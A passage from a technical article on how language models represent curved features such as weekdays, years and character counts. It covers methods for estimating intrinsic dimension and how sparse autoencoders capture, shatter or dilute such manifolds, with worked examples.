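Both coordinates can be read linearly, and the resulting vector adds to other features as before. Engels and colleagues agree, and call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace. But the two directions alone don't capture the constraint that points must lie on the circle, since they also allow (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are not on it. Any rotated pair of axes would describe the circle equally well, so neither axis is a natural feature. The code is also not sparse, because both coordinates are nonzero almost everywhere on the circle.

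The other reply is that a curve amounts to many local directions. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as descriptions of the same object, both correct up to reconstruction error. They add that using the latents alone imposes a "complexity tax", because an attention head's single rotation of the curve becomes a long list of interactions between pairs of latents. But they made little progress when they started with probes, and the latents led them to the right quantities. For the more semantic steps of the task, they had no curve and relied on latents throughout.

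Irreducible curves refute the claim that every feature is a single direction with its own strength. The claim that features add still holds, and Olah considers it the more important half of the hypothesis. The remaining dispute is largely about whether curves or single directions are the more useful description, since both can reconstruct the same activations. The choice matters in practice when someone relies on distances along the curve or on the points between known values.

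### What distance along a curve means

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) treats a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. For example, the values could be the dates of the year, with distance measured in days. Each active feature adds ρv to the model's representation, where ρ is the feature's strength and the unit vector v encodes its value. If v varies continuously with the value, and different values have different vectors, then the set of vectors has the same topology as the set of values. An interval becomes a curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and a few discrete values become separate points.

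Their further hypothesis is that, for values a short distance s apart, the cosine between the vectors is a function g(s²) that decreases from 1. The lengths of paths then follow:

1. For small s, the cosine is approximately 1 + g′(0)s², where g′(0) is negative.
2. The squared straight-line distance, 2 minus twice the cosine, is then about −2g′(0)s².
3. Each short step therefore has a length of √(−2g′(0)) times s, and the same factor applies to the whole path.

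Length along the curve is proportional to the angle, by a factor of 1 for a unit circle and √2 for the five-dimensional curve with ripples. On the rippled curve, opposite points have a higher cosine than points 104° apart, so the cosine is an unreliable measure of how far apart points are over long distances.

Modell and colleagues estimated path lengths by linking each point to its nearest neighbours. For text embeddings of dates, path length had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days. Colours fitted a wheel of hues only weakly. In GPT-2 Small, the years of the twentieth century lay in almost perfect order, but the distances between them did not match the number of years. The distances fitted the scale log(2019 − year) much better (correlation 0.99), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900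 to 1910.

The good fit for years is weaker evidence than it looks, because any ordered curve can be rescaled to fit perfectly. It would be stronger evidence if the researchers had fixed the scale in advance and the same scale had then fit other models.

### Seven days or a continuous ring

Weekdays are a hard case because there are only seven of them. Engels and colleagues noticed that the activations in their weekday group lie at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. But in Mistral 7B, adding "very early" or "very late" to a day shifted the activation towards the day before or after, which suggested that the model represents time continuously.

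Gupta and colleagues tested this suggestion, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, by fitting a smooth ring through the averages for the seven days. Clock times moved activations around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. In prompts that required an hour as the answer, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the ring's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model thus represents the time of day almost entirely outside the ring's plane.

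The researchers also found nothing else between the days. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activations moved towards the centre along the line of one of the days, rather than around the ring. In web text, the activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter disappeared once the researchers subtracted the shift that the preceding words caused equally in all seven days.

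When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation around the ring at constant speed, the model's later activity and output changed in steps, moving slowly near each day and quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues reported smooth changes, but they intervened near the output, where Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response. The steps are the weaker part of the evidence for seven separate states, because it is unclear whether slow change reliably marks the states a model normally occupies. Continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently.

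Seven exact points have an intrinsic dimension of 0, although they span a plane. Under a literal reading of the reducibility test, they are a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains 2/7 of the inputs. The softened index, M, is only slightly different for the seven points than for a full circle. If the days are equally common, M is 0.29 for a regular heptagon and 0.22 for the circle, and noise would blur even that gap.

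Like the months, the weekdays could be separate one-dimensional features lying in one plane, which would look like seven spokes. The character count is a stronger case for a multi-dimensional feature, because its values fill the curve and the model distinguishes many of them.

### A feature whose strength also varies

A feature can be present more or less strongly, whatever its value. In the groups that Engels and colleagues found, the first principal component usually measured this strength, which also set the radius of the circle in the next two components, so the full shape was closer to a cone. Gurnee and colleagues note more generally that scaling a single point traces a ray, while scaling a curve sweeps out a surface that narrows to a point at the origin.

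A single direction cannot represent value and strength separately, because the vector 2w could mean a value of 2 at strength 1 or a value of 1 at strength 2. A circle can represent the value by the angle and the strength by the radius. The undecided prompts fit this description, since a day's activation had the same angle as in prompts with one definite day, but its average radius was 21–27% smaller.

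Varying strength can also make the reducibility test give the wrong result. Suppose the angle is uniform and the radius r has the density r·e^(−r²/2). The two coordinates are then independent normal variables, so the test classes the feature as separable even though its value is an angle on a circle. Modell and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling every vector to length one, which works only after the other active features are removed from the activation. Without the scaling, a measurement of the cloud's dimension can count strength as an extra coordinate, giving 2 for a circle whose intrinsic dimension is 1.

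## Estimating intrinsic dimension

A mathematical circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but a network's layer gives us only a finite, noisy sample of points with other features mixed in. Some estimators measure how many axes the sample spreads along, and others measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. A curved feature can get different estimates from the two methods, so an estimate is hard to interpret unless the method is named.

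### Spread along axes

Principal component analysis describes the spread of a cloud by the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of its covariance matrix, which are the variances along its main axes. Researchers often count the axes needed to reach a threshold, such as the 95% of variance that gave six dimensions for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

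The participation ratio equals 6 if six eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and it falls towards 1 as one eigenvalue dominates. For eigenvalues of 9 and 1, it is (9 + 1)² / (9² + 1²) = 100/82, or about 1.2.

The formula can also be derived from distances. In a Gaussian cloud, the squared distance between two random points is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, one for each axis. A scaled chi-squared variable with the same mean and variance as this sum has exactly (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² degrees of freedom. In *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, Hadfield (2026) uses moment matching to define a dimension from the eigenvalues, but notes that many data sets do not resemble a Gaussian cloud.

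Curvature is the typical reason these methods fail. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, point out that principal components of the whole data set give the wrong intrinsic dimension for a nonlinear manifold. Computing them within small regions, where a curve is nearly straight, avoids this problem, but according to *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation of Submanifolds in Rd*, the researcher then has to choose the size of the regions and decide which eigenvalues count as large.

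### Growth in the number of neighbours

If points fill a d-dimensional shape evenly, the number within distance r of a given point grows as rᵈ. Doubling r doubles the number on a curve and quadruples it on a surface.

Correlation dimension applies this rule to all pairs of points at once. Let C(r) be the fraction of pairs less than r apart. The estimated dimension is the slope of the straight part of a plot of log C(r) against log r. On a circle of radius 1, about 3.2% of pairs are closer than 0.1 and 6.4% are closer than 0.2, so the slope is log(6.4/3.2)/log 2 = 1.

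A plot can have more than one straight part. For a video of a rotating hand, Levina and Bickel estimated a dimension of 19.7 from the range they would normally use and 3.9 from another.

Their own method uses the k nearest neighbours of each point, where k now counts neighbours instead of active features. If Tⱼ is the distance from a point x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at x is

d̂(x) = (k − 1) / Σⱼ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ), summed over j from 1 to k − 1

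In a high-dimensional cloud of points, most of a point's k nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the k-th one, so the logarithms of the distance ratios are small and the estimate is large. For three neighbours at distances 1, 1.5 and 2, the logarithms are ln(2/1) = 0.69 and ln(2/1.5) = 0.29, and the estimate is 2/0.98, or about 2.0.

The formula is the maximum likelihood estimate if the density of points is constant throughout the neighbourhood. At a single point, its standard deviation is about d/√(k − 3), or nearly a quarter of d for k = 20. Levina and Bickel therefore averaged over all points and over values of k from 10 to 20. In their simulations, the correlation dimension was slightly less biased than their estimator, but its standard deviation was at least ten times as large. Every method they tested underestimated high dimensions.

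### TwoNN: two neighbours per point

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, reduce the neighbourhood to two points. Their method, TwoNN, uses only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ of the distances to a point's second and first neighbours:

1. Assume that the density is constant out to the second neighbour. The volume of the ball that reaches the first neighbour and the volume of the shell between the two neighbours are then independent, with the same exponential distribution.
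2. The ball that reaches the second neighbour is μᵈ times as large as the one that reaches the first. The shell is therefore μᵈ − 1 times as large as the inner ball, and the density cancels out of this ratio.
3. It follows that μ exceeds a value t with probability t⁻ᵈ.
4. The logarithm of μ therefore has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. For N points, the maximum likelihood estimate is

d̂ = N / Σ log μᵢ

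Suppose five points have these ratios:

| Ratio μ | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log μ | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The logarithms sum to 2.47, so the estimate is 5/2.47, or about 2.0. With only five points, the estimate is imprecise. Even if the ratios were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 4.1.

The ratio of 3.0 contributes 44% of the sum, so a few outliers can dominate the estimate. Facco and colleagues therefore sort the ratios and plot −log(1 − F) against log μ, where F is the fraction of ratios no larger than μ. They then drop the largest 10% of the ratios and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope of this line is the estimate. In the example, fitting the line to the four smaller ratios gives a slope of 2.3.

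Dropping the outliers raised the estimate for a heavy-tailed cloud in 20 dimensions from 6.05 to 22.16. It made little difference for a 14-dimensional cube (14.09 before and 13.91 after). But deleting large ratios before applying the maximum likelihood formula makes the estimate too high, because large ratios are rarer in higher dimensions. In the example, it would give 4/1.38, or 2.9. The R package *intRinsic* (2021) offers both versions and a Bayesian one, and lets users set the share of extreme ratios to exclude.

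TwoNN is the k = 2 case of the Levina–Bickel method, except that it averages the logarithms over all points before taking the inverse. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends TwoNN to ratios between the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 64th and the 32nd. The resulting estimator, Gride, is more robust to noise than TwoNN and can measure the dimension at several scales.

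### Two correct answers for a circle

For 1,000 points drawn uniformly at random from a circle of radius 1, each coordinate has a variance of 1/2 and the two are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 1²/(1/4 + 1/4) = 2. The average gap between adjacent points is 0.006. At that scale the arc is practically straight, so the ratios of second- to first-nearest-neighbor distances have the distribution expected for a line, and TwoNN gives about 1, with a standard error of 0.03.

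Both answers are right, because the participation ratio here measures the span dimension and TwoNN measures the intrinsic dimension. They differ more for the closed curve with rippled cosines from the character-count research, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 4, or 5 if the average vector is not subtracted first.

The TwoNN result assumes that the points are random. If they are instead the corners of a regular heptagon, each point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the estimate is infinite. Researchers often study features such as weekdays or character counts using one average vector per value. These averages can be almost evenly spaced along a simple curve, and TwoNN would then give far too high a dimension.

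### Scale, sample size and density

Any noise gives the cloud extra dimensions at distances as small as the noise. Facco and colleagues spread 50,000 points over a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. On random subsets of about 1,000 points, TwoNN estimated the dimension as 2. On larger subsets, the estimate rose because nearest neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect their distances. More data can make the estimate worse, so they recommend repeating it on subsets of different sizes and looking for a plateau. For 1,032 images of handwritten 2s, the estimate plateaued at 13.4 on subsets of 300 to 500 images and was higher on the full set.

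Large neighbourhoods have the opposite problem because they include the manifold's bends. On a circle of radius 1, the local slope of the correlation-dimension plot is 1.00 at a distance of 0.1, 1.10 at a distance of 1, and 1.84 at a distance of 1.8. A useful scale must be larger than the noise and smaller than the bends, and some data have no such scale.

In high dimensions, small neighbourhoods are empty. If 10,000 points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, the nearest one to the centre is typically about 0.01 away in two dimensions, 0.63 away in 20 and 0.91 away in 100. When the nearest neighbours are this far away, the assumption of constant density has to hold across most of the cloud. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel method on data of known dimension and found that the underestimate grew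 drastically with the true dimension.

Uneven density is a smaller problem for TwoNN, which needs the density to be constant only out to the second neighbour. It matters more for Gride and the Levina–Bickel method when k is large.

### Repeated words

Repeated words in text are another source of error in estimates of intrinsic dimension. Activation vectors for the same word in different contexts usually lie closer to one another than to vectors for other words, so each word forms its own small cloud. An estimate can measure the dimension of either a single cloud or the arrangement of all the clouds.

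Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, measured this effect with samples of 10,000 nouns in context. They varied the number of distinct nouns from 1 to 10,000 and applied Gride to the activations of Qwen3-8B. If each noun occurs more than k times, all k neighbours of a point can belong to the same noun, and the estimate measures how context changes that noun's representation. If each noun occurs at most k/2 times, both distances in the ratio must involve other nouns. The switch therefore begins when the number of distinct words is

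N/k

For 10,000 points and k = 128, the predicted switch is at about 78 distinct words. Below that number, more distinct words lowered the dimension estimate, and above it, more words raised the estimate until it levelled off. The switch appeared at all six scales tested, in seven other models, and with the Levina–Bickel estimator.

The switch can reverse a comparison. In an ordinary sample, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. But the sample had over 2,600 distinct nouns and only about 43 prepositions, so with k = 128, a noun's neighbourhood had to include other nouns, while a preposition's could consist mostly of occurrences of the same word. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each class, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

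The formula assumes that each word has its own cloud of points. This held in early and middle layers, where nearly all of a point's nearest neighbours belonged to the same noun as the point itself. In the last layers of the most varied samples, the share fell to 20–40%, still far above chance.

### Other features in the same vector

Superposition creates a further difficulty because an activation vector is the sum of all active features. Suppose a weekday lies on a circle of radius 1 and ten other features are active at the same time, each with its own perpendicular direction and a strength that varies independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The activation vectors then have an intrinsic dimension of 11 and a participation ratio of 5.9, although the weekday circle is still one-dimensional. Estimating the dimension of one concept therefore requires removing the others, and every method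 of removing them affects the estimate.

The simplest method is to average over contexts. If we average 100 contexts for each day, the variance of each unrelated feature falls by a factor of 100, and the participation ratio drops to 2.03. But averaging also hides any real variation within a day, and it leaves only seven points, which are too few and too evenly spaced for TwoNN.

A template holds the surrounding words fixed while the concept varies. Bhalla and colleagues used templates in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as age, temperature and colour, then plotted principal components. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another coordinate. Using several templates makes repeated words a problem again, because the nearest neighbour of "Monday" in one template may be "Monday" in another. TwoNN then measures differences between templates rather than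 between days. In the extreme case, Osman and colleagues sampled a single noun in 10,000 contexts, so all of the measured dimension came from the context.

Projecting the activations onto a few directions removes only what is perpendicular to them. It also limits the dimension to the number of directions, so points projected onto a plane can't have a dimension above 2. A projection can make a curve cross itself, which brings distant parts of the curve close together and raises the estimated dimension near the crossing.

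A reconstruction of the activation from one group of latents is similarly limited, since it cannot have more dimensions than the group has latents. It also includes anything those latents have absorbed or hedged from other features. If two neighbouring latents can vary in strength independently, their output fills a two-dimensional wedge, even if the concept has only one coordinate.

### What the points represent

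The same estimator answers a different question for each kind of point:

| Points | One point for each | What the dimension describes |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at a layer | token or text | the variety of the text and of everything the model adds to it |
| Activations for one concept | occurrence, or value after averaging | the concept and whatever the isolation failed to remove |
| Decoder directions | latent | how the dictionary spreads over the layer |
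| Output of a group of latents | token on which the group fires | the part of the activation that the group reconstructs |

The participation ratio of the uncentred decoder directions is the square of the number of latents divided by the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix. It is about 2,020 for 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions. A much lower value for a real dictionary would mean its directions are concentrated along fewer axes, but would not show that any feature is curved.

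Most published estimates of intrinsic dimension are for whole layers. The evidence that the character count and the weekday and month circles have an intrinsic dimension of 1 comes from the order of the points along the curve rather than from an estimate based on neighbouring points.

### Results by layer

The intrinsic dimension of a whole layer's activations usually rises and then falls with depth. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) applied TwoNN to transformers trained on protein sequences and on images, averaging the activations over each sequence. In three protein models of increasing size, the estimate peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers. It then fell to between 5 and 7 in all three, despite layer widths ranging from 480 to 2560, and rose again near the output. In three image models,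 it peaked at about 25, 28 and 32, then fell to around 22.

Neighbouring points shared a meaningful label, such as a protein family or an image class, most often in the layers with low estimates. During training, the peak in the estimates appeared before the later layers compressed. In one test on images, averaging over sequences lowered the estimate without changing the overall pattern.

The results for text were preliminary. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the intrinsic dimension had three peaks and two minima, and sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the first minimum.

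In later research on text, *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) reports a phase of high intrinsic dimension in the middle layers of five language models, across three data sets. The activations in this phase are the first to be useful for other tasks, and one model's activations can predict another's. Models that entered the phase at an earlier layer were better at predicting text.

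*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) reports that the layers with the highest dimension also tend to be the best at predicting people's brain responses to language. This link suggests that the estimates measure something important about a layer, but not that they measure the number of coordinates on a manifold.

Osman and colleagues found the central peak both within the clouds of single words and across the whole vocabulary, so repeated words probably do not cause it. Samples near the switch between the two also had a sharper peak in the later layers, which they regard as an artefact.

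Whether the dimension rises and then falls also depends on how it is measured. Hadfield's eigenvalue-based dimension fell as token embeddings passed through the layers of BERT-base and a small distilled DeepSeek model.

### Whether a layer can raise the dimension

Schulte and Rügamer argue that estimates that rise across a network's layers cannot reflect the true intrinsic dimension. Almost all components of a neural network are Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. A Lipschitz function can fold or flatten a manifold but cannot raise its dimension, so the true dimension should never increase between layers. Yet the Gride estimates for the final token of 10,000 text prompts rose through the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

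They attribute this to the activation vectors moving apart. In early layers, the distances to near and more distant neighbours grow by similar amounts, which brings the ratios between them closer to 1. For example, if distances of 1 and 1.5 both grow by 2, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.17, and the TwoNN estimate from that one point rises from 2.5 to 6.5. The estimates also closely follow the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is high when the variance is spread over many axes. Schulte and Rügamer therefore interpret the estimates as measures of how widely the variance is spread.

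The theorem rules out the strict reading of the estimates, but they are still meaningful because the theorem describes the limit of infinitely small distances, which no finite sample reaches. For example, a thousand points on a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001 look like a line, and TwoNN gives about 1. A layer that multiplies the width by 10,000 turns the strip into a square, for which TwoNN gives about 2. The true dimension is 2 in both cases, but the estimate rises because the width, which was negligible, now varies as much as the length.

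Facco and colleagues make a similar point about molecules, where the mathematically correct dimension counts every possible movement of every atom, but most of those movements are too small to matter. They want to know the number of directions in which the molecule can move substantially.

The strict definition is even less useful for language models. A model has finitely many tokens, so texts of finite length can produce at most a countable set of activation vectors. Schulte and Rügamer show that such a set has dimension 0, so under this definition no language model's activations could form a one-dimensional circle or curve. An estimate for a language model therefore has to specify its scale.

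### The count of effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a different number that is easy to confuse with intrinsic dimension. They run an autoencoder on many inputs and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

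F is 4 if four latents have equal shares, and about 3.4 if their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights.

The formula contains no angles or distances. A circle covered by ten equally active latents has an F of 10, a span dimension of 2 and an intrinsic dimension of 1. Two latents with identical directions count as two effective features, although together they span only one dimension. F can therefore be interpreted as the number of neurons needed to store the features without interference only if the latents correspond to separate features.

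F also depends on the autoencoder. For a small network with 64 hidden neurons, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the L1 penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if it was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only networks analysed with identical autoencoder settings. In one layer of Pythia 70M, about 21,000 latents fired at least once. The paper gives the effective number as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, so that figure is uncertain. Across the layers, F rose early and then fell, much like the estimates of intrinsic dimension, though this similarity doesn't show that the two quantities are the same.

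### Checking an estimate

The known errors suggest a procedure for testing any estimate of a concept's dimension:

1. Define what a point is, remove exact duplicates, and count how often each word occurs. Duplicates make r₁ zero, and the number of distinct words relative to N/k shows whether the neighbourhoods lie within single words.
2. Compute the participation ratio and at least two estimators based on neighbours. A participation ratio well above the other estimates suggests a curve or a curved surface, if the sample is large enough.
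3. Repeat the estimates at several scales, with Gride or with random subsets. If there is no plateau, report the estimate as a function of scale instead of a single number.
4. Generate a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance matrix and the same number of points. A circle and its matching Gaussian both have a participation ratio of 2, but TwoNN gives about 1 for the circle and about 2 for the Gaussian. If the real data and the Gaussian give the same result, there is no evidence of a curve.
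5. Generate shapes of known dimension, add unrelated features and repeated values at realistic rates, and apply the same averaging or projection. R-universe hosts a package with several estimators and functions that generate such test data. This control shows how large the bias is at the actual sample size.
6. Hold the concept fixed and vary only the context. If "Monday" alone gives the same dimension as all seven days together, the estimate is measuring the context.
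7. Change the template, the number of principal components and the group of latents. A dimension that changes with these choices may belong to the method of isolation and not to the concept.

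## How a sparse autoencoder represents a curved feature

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a curved feature accurately in more than one way. For the circle of weekdays, two latents could act as coordinates, each day could have its own latent, or many latents could cover overlapping parts of the circle. Bhalla and colleagues define these arrangements, prove when the coordinate arrangement should appear, and test which arrangements trained dictionaries use. The arrangement determines how a researcher can find a curve in a dictionary, because a single latent may cover only a small part of the curve.

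### Capture, shattering and dilution

Let M be a manifold with span dimension q. A dictionary captures M at precision ε if some fixed group S of at most q latents reconstructs every point x of M without help from the others:

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)vᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the latents i in S

If a dictionary has more than q latents for M, it can use different ones in different regions. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. They compare it to place cells in the brain, each of which fires when an animal is in one small area. Tiling has two forms:

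- Shattering: the sets of latents active at different points barely overlap, so the latents divide the manifold into separate patches.
- Dilution: these sets overlap heavily, but no group of q or fewer latents accounts for the whole manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish the arrangements using restricted R², the share of a manifold's variance that a limited number of latents reconstructs. The table gives this score for three ways of coding a circle of radius 1. The shattering code has ten directions spaced 36° apart and activates only the one nearest the point. The diluted code has the same ten directions but activates every latent whose direction has a positive cosine with the point, at 0.4 times that cosine.

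| Code | Latents | Active at each point | R² from 2 latents | R² from 5 latents | R² from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Shattering | 10 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Dilution | 10 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 1 |

The scores for two and five latents assume evenly spaced choices. All three codes reconstruct the circle almost perfectly, so a low reconstruction error does not show which one an autoencoder has learned.

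The number of latents that can fire at once limits how an autoencoder can represent a curved feature. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that k active latents reach only a flat subspace of at most k dimensions, while a curved manifold bends away from its tangent plane by an amount that grows with the square of the distance from the point of tangency. An autoencoder that can use only one latent at a time for a circle has to switch latents as the point moves around it.

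### When capture should happen

The main theorem gives conditions under which the trained directions are good enough for capture:

- M lies in a flat subspace of q dimensions, which may be shifted away from the origin.
- The decoder directions of some q latents span that subspace.
- The coherence μ of the dictionary is below 1/(2q − 1), the classical condition for recovering q active features.
- The reconstruction error on M is at most λ.

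An idealised decoder then captures M at a precision proportional to λ. This decoder keeps the trained directions but replaces the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one direction at a time and refits all the coefficients after each step. The proof compares two codes for the same point:

1. After subtracting the shift, every point of M has an exact code that uses only the q spanning latents.
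2. The decoder's code reconstructs the point to within λ, so the difference between the two codes produces a vector no longer than λ.
3. Because the dictionary is incoherent, the decoder's code can put only a small total weight on latents outside the spanning group. This weight is at most a multiple of λ, and the multiple grows without limit as μ approaches 1/(2q − 1).
4. Every decoder direction has length one, so dropping the outside latents changes the reconstruction by no more than their total weight.

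A trained encoder differs from this ideal partly because it computes its code in a single pass, which leaves an amortization gap. Its activations also cannot be negative, whereas the exact code in the proof can have negative entries. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) note in *Structuring Sparsity* that non-negative codes reach only a cone within a subspace. For example, two perpendicular latents reach only a quarter of a circle around the origin.

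An offset solved this problem for the single circle in the toy experiment of Engels and colleagues. But the decoder adds the same offset to its reconstruction of every input. On a token unrelated to weekdays, both latents would have to fire at strength 1 to cancel an offset of (−1, −1), and the sparsity term penalizes latents that are always on.

A third latent would also let non-negative codes cover the circle, but the theorem requires a coherence below 1/3 for a circle, and three directions in a plane always have a coherence of at least 1/2. The theorem therefore does not cover the simplest sparse, non-negative code for a circle.

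The theorem also applies to only one manifold at a time. If four circles are active together, their joint code has eight active latents, and the same argument works only if the coherence is below 1/15.

Some autoencoders treat latents as points instead of directions and reconstruct an activation as a weighted average of nearby points. Bhalla and colleagues prove that this design cannot separate manifolds that occur together in perpendicular subspaces. Each learned point represents one combination of the two manifolds, so if the second manifold always contributes a vector of length 2 or more, every point lies at least 2 − ε from the first. They therefore focus on autoencoders that use directions.

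### A test with known manifolds

To see which arrangement training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built data from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each, rescaled all 48 to the same average size, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each sample was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus very slight noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million samples, with k between 3 and 25.

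For each shape, they calculated restricted R² as follows:

1. Take the test samples that contain the shape, and record its true contribution to each.
2. Choose the decoder direction that explains the most variance of these contributions, remove the part it explains, and repeat until n latents are chosen.
3. Set all other latents to zero, decode, and compare the result with the true contributions.

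A captured shape would score near 1 when n equals the span dimension. The scores were highest near k = 4 and fell on either side. Two other measures tracked this change: how many latents fire on at least a tenth of a shape's points, and how widely each latent's firing spreads over the shape. The shapes were shattered when few latents were active, and the codes were diluted when many were, because several redundant latents fired at each point.

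The best setting is unlikely to capture the shapes fully. The span dimensions of the eight types average 2.6, so four active shapes need about ten coordinates. With k = 4, each shape gets one active latent on average, and two latents that are active one at a time can explain at most half of a circle's variance. A separate analysis of which latents fire together found the clearest groups at a k of about 8–16, which is a better match for the ten or so coordinates needed.

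The data are also less crowded than they seem. The 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, so they could have fit in 128 dimensions without overlapping. They overlap only because they were placed at random. Rescaling also makes some variants, including all six circles, identical in shape.

### Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. They trained five kinds of autoencoder (ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance, which 16 of the 25 listed autoencoders did. The nine concepts were colour, temperature, age, geography, weekday, year, formality, sentence length and political bias.

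On average, restricted R² rose as they added latents, until the number of latents was well above the span dimension. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute these manifolds.

The measurement could exaggerate the spread across latents in two ways. First, the procedure chooses latents by direction, so after picking one, it gives a low rank to any other with a similar direction, even one that fires on a different part of the curve. A better choice of latents might reach the same score with fewer. Second, the samples for sentence length and formality are ordinary sentences, which differ in many ways besides the concept. Unless the researchers removed that variation first, representing it takes latents too.

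The tuning curves, which plot a latent's activation against the concept's value, are more direct evidence of tiling. For the concept of years, the ten most important latents in each dictionary had smooth, overlapping curves, each covering a limited range. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the company behind the research, describes a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end of the temperature range and a latent for extreme heat that fires at the other.

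Most dictionaries also had latents for the last digit of the year, which fire once every ten years, alongside latents for the decade. Ten digit latents and twenty decade latents can identify 200 years, with two active at a time. This takes fewer latents than giving each year its own. But the digit latents may just detect a token. Llama 3 splits long numbers into pieces of up to three digits, so the last token of "1984" is "4", and the researchers read the activation at that token.

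For weekdays, they sampled points from the space of the three leading principal components and coloured each by its most active latent. Different latents were most active around different days. The borders between their regions followed the pattern that Hindupur and colleagues predict, angular for TopK and flat for the L1 design. If the model represents the days as seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest, then one latent per day is a reasonable description, and the autoencoder has not split a continuous feature into pieces.

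### Steering between averages

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether these shapes influence the model's output. For temperature, they divided the prompts into bins and averaged the activations in each bin, using enough principal components to cover 90% of the variance. They then moved in small straight steps from one average to the next, adding each displacement to the activation of a prompt from the middle of the range. They recorded the probabilities of "freezing", "cold", "chilly", "nice", "warm", "hot" and "burning" after the words "which is".

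The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order, and the same method worked for colours and weekdays. The order is more informative than the smoothness, because small changes to an activation usually cause small changes in the output anyway. The experiment supports the claim that the model uses positions along the shape. It used averages of activations instead of latents, so it does not show how well a dictionary would steer the model.

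### Finding the latents that belong together

If a curve is spread over many latents, the researcher has to find the group without knowing the concept in advance. They can start by counting how often latents fire together, but two latents may co-occur because they represent the same curve or because their topics tend to appear in the same text. Bhalla and colleagues use a pairwise Ising model to separate direct links between latents from indirect ones.

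Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is silent. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

where the left-hand sum includes each pair once. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the link between latents i and j once the states of all the others are known. It is zero exactly when the two are independent given the rest.

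With only two latents, the coupling follows directly from the four counts used for the phi coefficient:

J = ¼ log( n₁₁n₀₀ / (n₁₀n₀₁) )

In the earlier example, where two latents both fire in 40 of 1,000 blocks, J is 1.02. If each latent fired as often as before but they shared only one block, instead of the five expected by chance, J would be −0.44.

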